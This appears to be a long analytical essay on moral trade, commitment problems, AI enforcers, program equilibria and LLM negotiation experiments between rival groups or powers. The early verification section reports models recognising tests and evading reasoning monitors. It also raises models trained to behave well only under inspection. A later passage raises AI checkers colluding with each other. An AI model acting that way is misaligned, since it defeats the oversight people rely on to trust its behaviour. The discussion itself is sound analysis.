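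Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 specified ways of running the code, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of the computer.

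Two groups could use proofs of this kind to check the software that carries out their deal. For example, they could prove that the escrow software releases money only when both sides have signed, though they would still need to confirm that the machine was running that software. Proving that an AI model will keep a promise is much harder. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to state "does not deceive its partners" as a property that a proof checker could test.

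For learned models, inspectors mostly have to rely on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its change log that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. A group could exploit a model's ability to recognise tests by training it to behave well only when it detected an inspector.

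It is harder for a model to fool an inspector in this way when the inspector checks records of real use. The hashing scheme would let an inspector sample what a model did at work, and a model that behaves well because it knows about the records is still keeping the deal. But the records can't reveal that a model is waiting to break the deal when something new happens, such as the start of a war.

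AI might also help with the harder question of what a group would have done without a deal. If a group left its decisions to an AI system, an inspector could run a copy that had no information about the offer and see what it chose. But the group could prepare a special copy for the inspector, and the system might detect that it was being tested and choose differently.

*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* expects AI negotiators to make bargains much easier to find and agree on, partly by using procedures that are hard to manipulate. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem still applies to such procedures if the negotiators can hide what their side wants. An AI mediator could avoid this problem by reading both groups' private files and reporting only whether a worthwhile deal existed and on what terms. Both groups would have to trust the mediator and believe that the other's files were genuine.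 Even then, if a group was still reflecting on its values, its files could show only how much it cared about something now.

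## What would make a deal binding when power shifts?

A group may be too strong to punish by the time inspectors discover that it has broken its promise. Its partner may foresee this and refuse the deal, even if the promise is sincere and both sides would gain. This is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break the deal and cannot bind itself now.

### Why there is usually a deal to make

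Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when dividing the stakes would leave both better off.

In Fearon's model, states A and B are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. The war would cost A an amount c and B an amount d, so fighting is worth p − c to A and 1 − p − d to B. A prefers peace if its share is more than p − c, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than p + d. Both sides prefer any split between those two points to war. The range is c + d wide, so such a split exists as long as war costs something.

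Suppose two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30.

The model assumes that neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to share out construction contracts. But he grants that nationalism has made territory much harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it, which fits the experiments on sacred values.

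Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might fight. One is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to exaggerate. Both may then be too confident to compromise, like ecologists and welfarists who each expect to win their race, and they can't always correct this by revealing what they know. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not have proved its strength to Russia without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder. A group with a new cyberweapon would face the same problem, since a demonstration could show its rival how to block the attack.

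The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything.

### Why the weaker side may attack first

Suppose A and B will compete for ten yearly prizes, each worth 1. In any year, either side can start a fight in which each loses 0.1 and the winner takes all the remaining prizes. A has a 50 percent chance of winning a fight now, but B is growing stronger, and from next year A's chance will be 10 percent.

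If A fights now, it can expect half of the ten prizes minus the 0.1 lost in fighting, or 4.9. If A waits, B can give it all of this year's prize. But next year B will be able to fight for the other nine prizes with a 90 percent chance of winning, which is worth 8.0 to B after the same loss. B will not settle for less than that, so A can get at most 1.0 from those nine years and 2.0 in total.

| What happens | A's total | B's total |
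|---|---|---|
| A fights now | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| A waits and gets the best terms B would later accept | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| They split every prize evenly | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both sides would do better with an even split than with a war. But from next year, B would get 4.5 by keeping to the split and 8.0 by fighting. A knows this, so it attacks while it still has an even chance of winning.

A fears the peace terms it would have to accept once B was stronger, even if it doesn't expect B to attack. Fearon sees a similar fear among German leaders in 1914, who expected Russia to grow more powerful. Russia could have promised not to use its new strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the First World War, but it may have made Germany more willing to risk war.

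In the example, peace is possible if A's chance of winning a war next year is at least about 42 percent, or if war is destructive enough. If that chance drops to 10 percent, each side would have to lose about 1.55 from fighting, more than fifteen times as much as in the example, for A to do as well by waiting.

The speed of the change matters more than its size. Suppose A's chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points a year, from 50 percent in the first year to 5 percent in the tenth. A ends weaker than in the original example, but the two sides can now keep the peace by giving A most of the early prizes. A gets 0.95 of the prize in the first year, 0.85 in the second, and so on down to 0.05 in the tenth.

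| Year | A's chance of winning | A's prizes from then on, with the deal | A's gain from fighting then | B's prizes from then on, with the deal | B's gain from fighting then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.00 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 45% | 4.05 | 3.95 | 4.95 | 4.85 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.80 | 1.70 | 4.20 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Neither side ever has a reason to fight, so the deal needs no enforcer. A sudden shift in power rules out such a deal because B would have to give A more than the whole prize in the first year.

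### Can moral trade close the gap?

Gains from moral trade can help make a deal binding, because whoever starts a war loses them. Suppose A and B also make trades worth 0.16 a year to each side, and that a war would end these trades permanently. Even with the sudden drop to 10 percent, B could now concede enough later prizes that A would get about 5.0 by waiting, slightly more than the 4.9 it would get by fighting.

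But B could also keep all nine later prizes. A's total would then be only 2.6, though it would still prefer the remaining trade to a hopeless war. If A expects this, it will fight now. Moral trade therefore reduces what the stronger side gives up by being generous, but does not guarantee that it will be generous.

Some trades would make the problem worse by shifting power. Finland and the Soviet Union went to war in 1939 after Finland refused to give up a few small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. Trading computing power could carry the same risk. If a group hands over chips in return for the closure of factory farms, its partner can use them to build weapons or to train the AI that will negotiate the next deal. Money and distant territory are safer to give, though the partner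 can buy chips with the money.

### When power comes from AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's model to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same model to conflict between humans and AI systems with their own goals. Much of his analysis also applies when the AI belongs to rival human groups.

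Goldstein's argument about shifts in power carries over almost completely. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and can help build better AI systems. Any of these could strengthen the group that owns the AI. He notes that sudden shifts have often come before wars or attacks. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A data centre could become a similar target.

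Several of Goldstein's reasons for expecting humans and AIs to misjudge each other's strength also apply between human groups. AI systems' test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war, and the systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs would analyse evidence differently. This matters less between human groups, though each might trust AI advisers that reach different conclusions.

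A shift in power is especially dangerous when one side can hide it. In the ten-prize example, suppose A's chance of winning will stay at 50 percent unless B is hiding a breakthrough that will cut it to 10 percent next year. If they are splitting each prize evenly, even a 3 percent probability of a hidden breakthrough would make A fight. If A instead got the whole first prize, with an even split afterwards, it would tolerate a probability of up to about 17 percent. So B can reduce the risk of a fight by giving A more at the start, but only up to a point.

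Goldstein's third worry applies least to conflicts between human groups. Enemies often limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points, because each side expects the other to notice them without being told. AIs might have no cities or civilians, so humans could not offer to spare these in exchange for the safety of their own. Human groups have both, and can agree to leave each other's cities alone. But this protection would be weaker if they put military data centres inside the cities, or fought mainly with digital weapons for which no such boundaries exist.

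### Growing in step

The most direct remedy is to stop power from shifting. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), two great powers agree to grow at the same rate, and each retaliates if the other takes slightly more than its share. This can work if each side can see the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

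Arms control treaties have relied on similar conditions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other and neither could safely attack. Groups with powerful AI could likewise each keep a way to disable the other's systems. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

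Retaliation has to come before the shift is too large to reverse. In the ten-prize example, the sides can compensate for a drop of 5 points in a year but not for a drop of 8. B also has a strong motive to hide its growth, because it gets 5.0 by growing in step with A and splitting the prizes but could get 8.5 by taking half of the first prize and revealing its new strength a year later. Forethought warns that a group might find it easy to build up the decisive technology in secret.

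The arrangement also fails if the first breach can destroy the victim. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The length of the peace they would otherwise enjoy makes no difference, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. In his model with a single prize worth 1, where each side loses 0.1 by fighting, no peace is self-enforcing if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points.

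### AI that punishes its owner

Forethought also suggests that groups could limit their own freedom to break a deal. Each could put an AI system in charge of retaliating against breaches and program it to act even when doing so no longer served the group's interests. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude version, meant to launch nuclear missiles if an attack had wiped out the leadership. An AI system could match its response to the size of the breach.

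A group could also install a system that would damage the group if it broke the deal. In the ten-prize example, B gains 3.5 by abandoning the even split in the second year. If a system inside B's territory would reliably destroy more than that in response, B would have no reason to break its promise, and A would have no reason to attack in the first year.

The difficulty is convincing A that the machine works. Forethought points out that A would have to verify what B's enforcement system would really do, which is as hard as monitoring B's other technology. B would also have a year to develop better AI, which might find a way to switch the machine off. The machine would have to resist every later system B built, while B controlled its power supply and the buildings around it.

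If a machine punishes breaches automatically, acting on a false report could be disastrous. A human leader who doubts a report can wait for more evidence. A machine could be designed to wait too, but the more freely it can do so, the less it deters breaches. A group could also use the same technology to commit itself to carrying out a threat.

### An enforcer that neither side controls

Courts and police solve many commitment problems within a country. Two powers could try to do something similar by jointly building a military force, run by AI systems, that would act against whichever side broke the deal. Forethought observes that such a force has never been feasible between great powers, because an enforcer strong enough to restrain them would be the most valuable thing to capture. It suggests that AI could change this, since the two sides could design the enforcer's motives together and,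 in principle, make them easy to verify and hard to tamper with.

That assumption is very optimistic, since nobody can yet verify the motives of AI systems. The enforcer would also have to keep growing stronger, or the rising power would overtake it. If it stayed stronger than everyone, it would be close to the single guardian that the groups were supposed to avoid by dividing power, though they could limit its authority to enforcing their bargains.

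A less drastic option is to merge some functions so that neither side can easily manage alone. The early members of the European Union did this with trade and competition policy, partly to make another war less likely. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Joint development would prevent a sudden shift in power, as long as neither side ran a second project in secret or seized the shared one.

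Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods could make a high-stakes deal binding, but is more hopeful than not, partly because the powers could combine several of them. It adds that leaders might reject the most promising methods as too strange or untested.

### Agents that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a different way to make promises credible, in which each player hands its decision to a program that can read the other player's program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can gain by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

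This makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. One simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one of them submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

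CliqueBot is too strict to be much use, because it defects against a program that behaves identically but contains one extra space. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, provided its proof system never proves anything false.

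Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so the proof system can prove that if X has a proof, X is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the theory of such programs with the proof checker Lean.

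According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), conditional programs can in theory sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Such programs could in principle solve the ten-prize problem. B could submit a program that splits every prize evenly unless A attacks, and A could submit one that keeps the peace only if it finds that commitment in B's code.

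However, the theory assumes that each player's program controls what the player does and that the player can't replace it later. B's promise doesn't bind it if its generals can ignore the program or if B can install a new one next year. A can read B's code to see what B has committed to, but B still needs a way to make the commitment last. The theory also doesn't specify which outcome the players should choose, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

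### What happens when language models play

Proofs about arbitrary programs are usually infeasible. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. Language models offer a less exact but more practical way to read an opponent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after they scrambled the names in the code. A peace treaty could hardly depend on a model that misreads about one program in eight.

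Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each copy had one of three instructions: to maximise its own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone (the cooperative type), or to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten separate matches. In each match, both sides wrote ten programs in turn, and from the second program on, they could see the opponent's previous one before writing. All three types scored best against the cooperative type, and the other two exploited it only moderately.

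The researchers also calculated which types of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could stabilise around either cooperative or deceptive agents. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximisers took over. Open code therefore allowed cooperation but didn't make it reliable.

Glass replaced the programs with nine strategies in plain English. One player reads how the other would behave in the same position, then decides whether to share a sum equally or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the strategies and made each decision. The highest-scoring strategy shared only with those that would share with it, and eight of the nine strategies, including its own copy, shared with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, because only the one that always shared would share with it.

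Every strategy in the tournament took both roles against every other, so each had reason to fear a reputation for taking everything. A group that expected to remain the stronger one would have much less to fear from that reputation, and so less reason to treat weaker groups well.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared other ways to support cooperation. It tested six language models (counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two) in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first on average and then in a simulated population where the more successful models had multiplied.

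| Arrangement | Average | After successful models multiply |
|---|---|---|
| A single game with no support | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners who can see each other's record | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each player's actions | 80% | 100% |

The contracts and mediators worked so well partly because the experiment's software enforced them, and rival powers have no such software. Repeated play needs no enforcer, but it worked in games where no player could eliminate another. In all these experiments, the stakes and the players' strength also stayed the same from round to round. The results therefore offer little evidence about what a model in A's position would do if it knew its partner was about to become much stronger.

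Greater openness between AI systems could also do harm. In experiments with partly hidden programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that players sustained more cooperation when they knew more about each other. They consider this a possible danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude instead. If two groups left their peace deal to AI negotiators that could read each other's code, the deal might last but suit the negotiators better than the groups.

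### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers have not yet agreed to anything like the arrangements above. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. These could help with Fearon's information problem. If one country's AI system malfunctions and disrupts the other's networks, a quick message might stop the other's leaders from mistaking the accident for an attack. But neither measure would stop a country from using a sudden lead to demand new terms.

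Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America noted that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

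These understandings set no limit on either country's computing power or AI capabilities. They include no announced inspections, penalties or enforcer. Even if both governments kept every promise, one could gain a decisive lead.

A rule can sometimes restrain enemies without an enforcer if it is simple and applies equally to both. Goldstein's example is the norm against using nuclear weapons, which each side respects partly because it expects the other to. A norm of keeping military AI under human control could work the same way. But a country could hand its military decisions to AI without its rival noticing, whereas everyone would know if it had used a nuclear weapon.

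## What happens when one side is much stronger, or has no seat?

An enforcer can hold two groups to the terms they accepted, but those terms may still be very unequal. The deals that a great power and a small neighbour would both accept can range from generous to the neighbour to barely better for it than conquest.

### How bargainers might split the gains

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for where two bargainers should settle. The rule scores each possible deal by multiplying the two sides' gains over their defaults. The deal with the largest product is called the Nash bargaining solution.

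Suppose two groups with linear values are dividing 100 units of resources. If neither gets anything without a deal, an even split gives the largest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500. If one group could secure 40 units on its own, only the remaining 60 are gains from trade. The rule divides these evenly, so the stronger group gets 70 units and the other gets 30.

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never leads to a deal when another would be better for both groups. It treats groups in identical positions alike. It leads to the same deal whatever scale each group uses to measure value, which helps when one cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. Finally, removing an option that the groups would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.

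Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last condition in 1975. Under their rule, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could make without pushing the other below its default. The table compares the two rules, with the first group's share before the second's.

| Situation | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Both have linear values and defaults of 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
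| Both have linear values, and the first has a default of 40 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| The second has diminishing values (the square root of its units) | 67 and 33 | 62 and 38 |
| The second wants only 10 units | 90 and 10 | 91 and 9 |

A group with diminishing values gets less under both rules. In the third row, moving from Nash's split to an even one would raise the second group's value by 22 percent but cut the first group's by 25 percent. The second group already has most of what it badly wants, and it has more to fear from ending up with nothing. But a smaller share can still satisfy a group, as in the last row, where Nash's rule gives the second group everything it wants.

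Forethought points out that the result also depends on when people bargain. If their values become more linear as they grow richer, the same rule will satisfy them less fully later.

### Should the terms follow power?

Tomasik applies Nash's rule to the deep ecologists and animal welfarists. If the odds favour the ecologists by four to one, the best deal is worth about 88 to them and 34 to the welfarists. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives almost the same result. With even odds, the welfarists would get about 61 under Nash's rule, so their strength matters far more to them than the choice between the two rules.

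Tomasik accepts that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, or "might makes right", though people may feel that everyone deserves an equal say. He defines power as each side's chance of winning if the struggle continued, which depends on its money, technology, political and cultural influence, and room to grow.

But power in this sense doesn't fully determine how resources are divided. The staple maker, for example, has only a one-in-three chance of winning a war, yet Nash's rule gives it half of all resources because its staples can hold paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because it ends up with 75 percent of the paperclips it could make with all the resources, compared with the 67 percent it could expect from fighting. A weak group can therefore improve its terms by finding something its rival values highly that it can provide with little sacrifice.

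People usually object that power-weighted terms are unfair. In 1955, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite imagined a pianist and a trumpeter in neighbouring flats with thin walls, both free to play during the same hour every evening. The trumpeter would rather have both instruments playing at once than silence, while the pianist would prefer silence. Braithwaite's solution gave the trumpeter about three evenings in five because he would mind a breakdown in the talks less. John Rawls replied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to what each side can threaten is not a conception of justice.

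Both can be right, because Rawls was asking what the neighbours owe each other and Tomasik is asking what self-interested groups will agree to. A group that shares out of prudence gives only what it must, and gives less as the other side weakens. If it shares out of fairness, it believes the other side has a claim, which may be just as strong when that side is helpless. Tomasik allows for this difference, saying that people can give every creature equal weight in their own values even though creatures won't count equally in the bargain between them.

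Giving every opinion equal weight also has problems. Tomasik describes a farmer who believes that African Americans should be slaves. A compromise between him and the opponents of slavery would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because the opponents have far more power. In the American South in 1800, however, the same method would have favoured the slaveholders.

### When the strong can simply take

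Suppose the winner of a war would get 100 units, and each side would lose 5 units in the fighting. A group with a 20 percent chance of winning can expect 15 units from fighting, so its rival has to offer at least that much to avoid war. A group with a 5 percent chance can expect nothing, and a weaker one does better to surrender everything than to fight. A rival who knows this has no need to offer the weaker group anything.

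The point at which this happens depends on the damage war would do as well as on the balance of power. If the weaker side lost 15 through the fighting itself, it would gain nothing from a war unless its chance of winning was above 15 percent. At or below that, it might still get terms if the stronger side believed it would resist anyway and do serious damage. Otherwise, its safety depends on whether the stronger side wants something it cannot take by force.

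Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that the strong often do. In his model, a superintelligent AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. He removes the humans' protections one at a time.

| What still protects the humans | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| They can punish theft, and it is worth their while | It buys the zinc |
| They can flee to a rival AI | If patient, it takes only some of the zinc, so that they stay |
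| They cannot flee, but will produce less if it takes everything | If patient, it taxes them |
| The AI has only one chance to take, but they have not yet produced the zinc | If patient, it pays in advance; otherwise it ignores them |

A patient AI has more reason to tax people instead of taking everything. Suppose taking everything gives it 10 units of zinc this year and only 1 in each later year, because people stop producing. Taxing gives it 4 every year, which is better if it values a unit next year more than two-thirds as much as a unit now. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why a settled autocrat might plunder less than a roving bandit.

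The last row draws on research into banditry in precolonial Africa. Nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet, so people who expect robbery can produce only enough to live on. A robber who wants more has to pay them before they produce it. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish nor escape the AI, and that the AI cares little about the future.

This conclusion depends on human work staying valuable and hard to replace. Suppose the AI could seize the mines and run them with machines that produced 6 units a year. Taking everything would then give it 10 units this year and 6 in every later year, compared with 4 a year from taxes. A more patient AI would find taking everything even more attractive.

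Thompson replies in a footnote that even if the AI were better at mining, it could leave mining to humans and do something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. Economists call this comparative advantage. But humans also need land, food and energy, and the AI might have better uses for those too. Horses could still do useful work after farmers bought tractors, but often not enough to pay for their feed.

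The model also sets a low standard for good treatment. Thompson argues that if the AI enslaved people, a patient owner would feed, educate and care for them if this made them more productive. This gives people a reason to expect survival, but not a tolerable peace. He acknowledges that people fare worse with each protection they lose.

The same reasoning applies to a powerful human group that cares nothing for its neighbours. Moral trade helps the neighbours most when conquest would spoil what the powerful group wants. For example, an army could close a weaker group's factory farms, but it could not make people sincerely adopt a religion. Forethought also gives a reason for restraint that is closer to fairness. Many value systems would be almost fully satisfied with a tiny share of the universe's resources, so a dominant group could provide for them while giving up very little. Forethought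 thinks people should aim for this.

### When one side has the better negotiator

Two groups with equal armies could still get unequal terms if one had a better AI bargaining for it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a better AI gets better terms in trades of people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then haggled for them without further instructions. The market ran four times. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

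Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were large, given the median price of $12. Haiku sold one broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku.

The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Participants later saw their results from all four runs, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had used both models in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these were colleagues trading household goods, and a government would probably examine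 a treaty more carefully.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar advantage in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. They compared three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest they tested. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, the weaker models earned about 9.5 percent less on average as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did. As buyers, the weaker models paid roughly 2 percent more. Some buyers told the seller their budget, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and then paid more than the list price.

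A more capable model does not always get the larger share of the gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and nearly all ended in agreement. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, while the most capable never did. But when the companies' best models negotiated with each other, Alibaba's, though highly capable, kept only 27 percent of the gains as a seller.

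The split depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be, which accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu could explain. This fits the idea that being able to wait gives a side bargaining power, but a group can now choose how patient its negotiator will be. If both sides choose patience, they may lose more through delay. In these experiments, the agents lost between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains to delay.

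Findings differ on how much other instructions matter. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analyses a large competition between AI agents, found that dominant tactics helped agents claim a larger share. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when people wrote the instructions for AI negotiators than when they negotiated for themselves.

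In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents information about their partner's preferences. The agents understood it but did not reliably get better terms, and the opening offers heavily influenced the final agreements. Better negotiators may learn to exploit such information, which would make it riskier for a weak group to reveal its preferences to a stronger one.

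Developers could also train agents to hold back. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. This would help a weak group only if the stronger side chose to use such an agent.

### Those who cannot bargain

Animals, people not yet born and most digital minds would have no negotiator. Suppose one group farms animals, another keeps conscious programs as servants, and each has limited its own practice because the other objects. Each group would gain 5 points from lifting its own limits and lose 2 points if the other group lifted its limits. If they agree to stop objecting, each group gains a net 3 points, but the animals and programs lose their protection.

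Ord calls effects like these negative moral externalities, meaning that a trade makes things worse according to the moral views of people outside it. He thinks they are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits of moral trade if people of all views take part. He also expects many trades to have good side effects. Victoria and Paul's deal, for example, should please other vegetarians and anyone who cares about the poor.

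His optimism is reasonable for a large market, where somebody is likely to speak up for animals. It is less convincing for a treaty between two or three powers, which might not include anyone who cares about animals. The trades between Dana, Eli and Farah also show that people can all take part and still end up worse off if each pair ignores the costs to the third.

Ord also considers trades that are bad on the correct moral view, even if nobody holds that view. Such trades are possible if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone believes. He answers that people's views probably cluster near the truth, so improving the world by their views should usually improve it by the correct one. He adds that if people were systematically wrong, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse, so it would be odd to single out trade for blame.

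People could be right about most things and still share one enormous blind spot. Forethought observes that societies overcame much past cruelty and discrimination because the victims protested, went on strike and organised. Chickens cannot do this, although people kill some 200 million of them every day. Developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, but their servitude might still be wrong. People who never come into existence cannot object to that either. Trade would not correct a blind spot that all the traders shared, and it could help them act on it more efficiently.

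Some groups without a seat will have allies who can bargain for them. Suppose a minority with 2 percent of all resources wants the majority to stop running computer programs that suffer. If switching to harmless programs would cost the majority 1 percent of all resources, the minority can pay for the whole change. If it would cost 3 percent, the minority can pay for at most two-thirds of it. How well the programs fare depends on their allies' wealth and the cost of switching, regardless of how many programs are suffering. The payment also goes to the people who would otherwise cause the suffering.

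Future people are in a similar position. A group may bargain hard for its own descendants, but it has less reason to protect its rival's. If two powers divide the galaxies between them, people born centuries later may have to live under whichever power got their galaxy.

### Why concentrated power leaves fewer partners

A group that has a seat can still lose it if the others join forces. Tomasik notes that with more than two parties, some may break away from a compromise and make their own deal. Suppose three equal groups share 100 units of resources, and any two could defeat the third without losses. If they split the resources evenly, two of them could seize the third group's share and take 50 each. The loser could then offer one of the winners 60 to change sides. However the groups divide the resources, some pair could do better by joining against the third, so no agreement is stable.

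Two groups would gain about 33 units between them by attacking the third, so they would leave it alone if they would lose more than that in the war. Moral trade can also protect the third group, if destroying it would lose the other two more than 33 units' worth of trade.

Each group that disappears also leaves the others with fewer trading partners, which weakens their bargaining position. Suppose a small group has a mine that is worth 20 to it and 60 to each of two great powers. If both powers bid, the price could rise close to 60. If one power absorbs the other, Nash's rule gives a price of 40, and the combined power may now be strong enough to take the mine without paying. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports a similar effect among AI negotiators. Every model it tested did worse as a buyer when the seller had a monopoly.

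Concentrated power also makes it less likely that anyone with a seat will care about those without one. Forethought argues similarly that a small group of powerful people is less likely to include someone who holds the correct moral view. Suppose one person in 100 would spend everything she controlled on protecting animals, and that adequate protection would take half a percent of all resources. If 1,000 people chosen at random shared power equally, those who cared would control enough to provide it about 97 percent of the time. If only five people did, the chance that even one of them cared would be about 5 percent.

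## When does bargaining turn into extortion?

A group that cares about animals can bargain on their behalf, but others can also threaten those animals to get what they want from the group. When Alice threatens to mistreat the animals Bob cares about unless he pays her, both prefer payment to the alternative, as in any other moral trade.

### What would have happened without Alice?

Forethought distinguishes threats from the trades it hopes for by comparing each deal with a world in which the other party never existed. Bob has reason to wish Alice had never existed, whether he pays her or not, but Paul should be glad that Victoria exists, because her donations help the poor.

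The comparison needs care because Bob may also prefer a world without people who are not threatening him. Suppose Alice runs factory farms for profit and has never heard of Bob. He would prefer a world without her, but if she later offers to close the farms for a fee, she gives him an option he did not have before. It therefore also helps to ask what Alice would do if nobody would pay her to stop.

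| What Alice proposes | Would Bob rather she had never existed? | Would she harm animals if nobody paid her to stop? | Kind of deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an animal sanctuary if Bob pays | No | No | Offer |
| Close her profitable farms if Bob pays | Yes | Yes | Offer |
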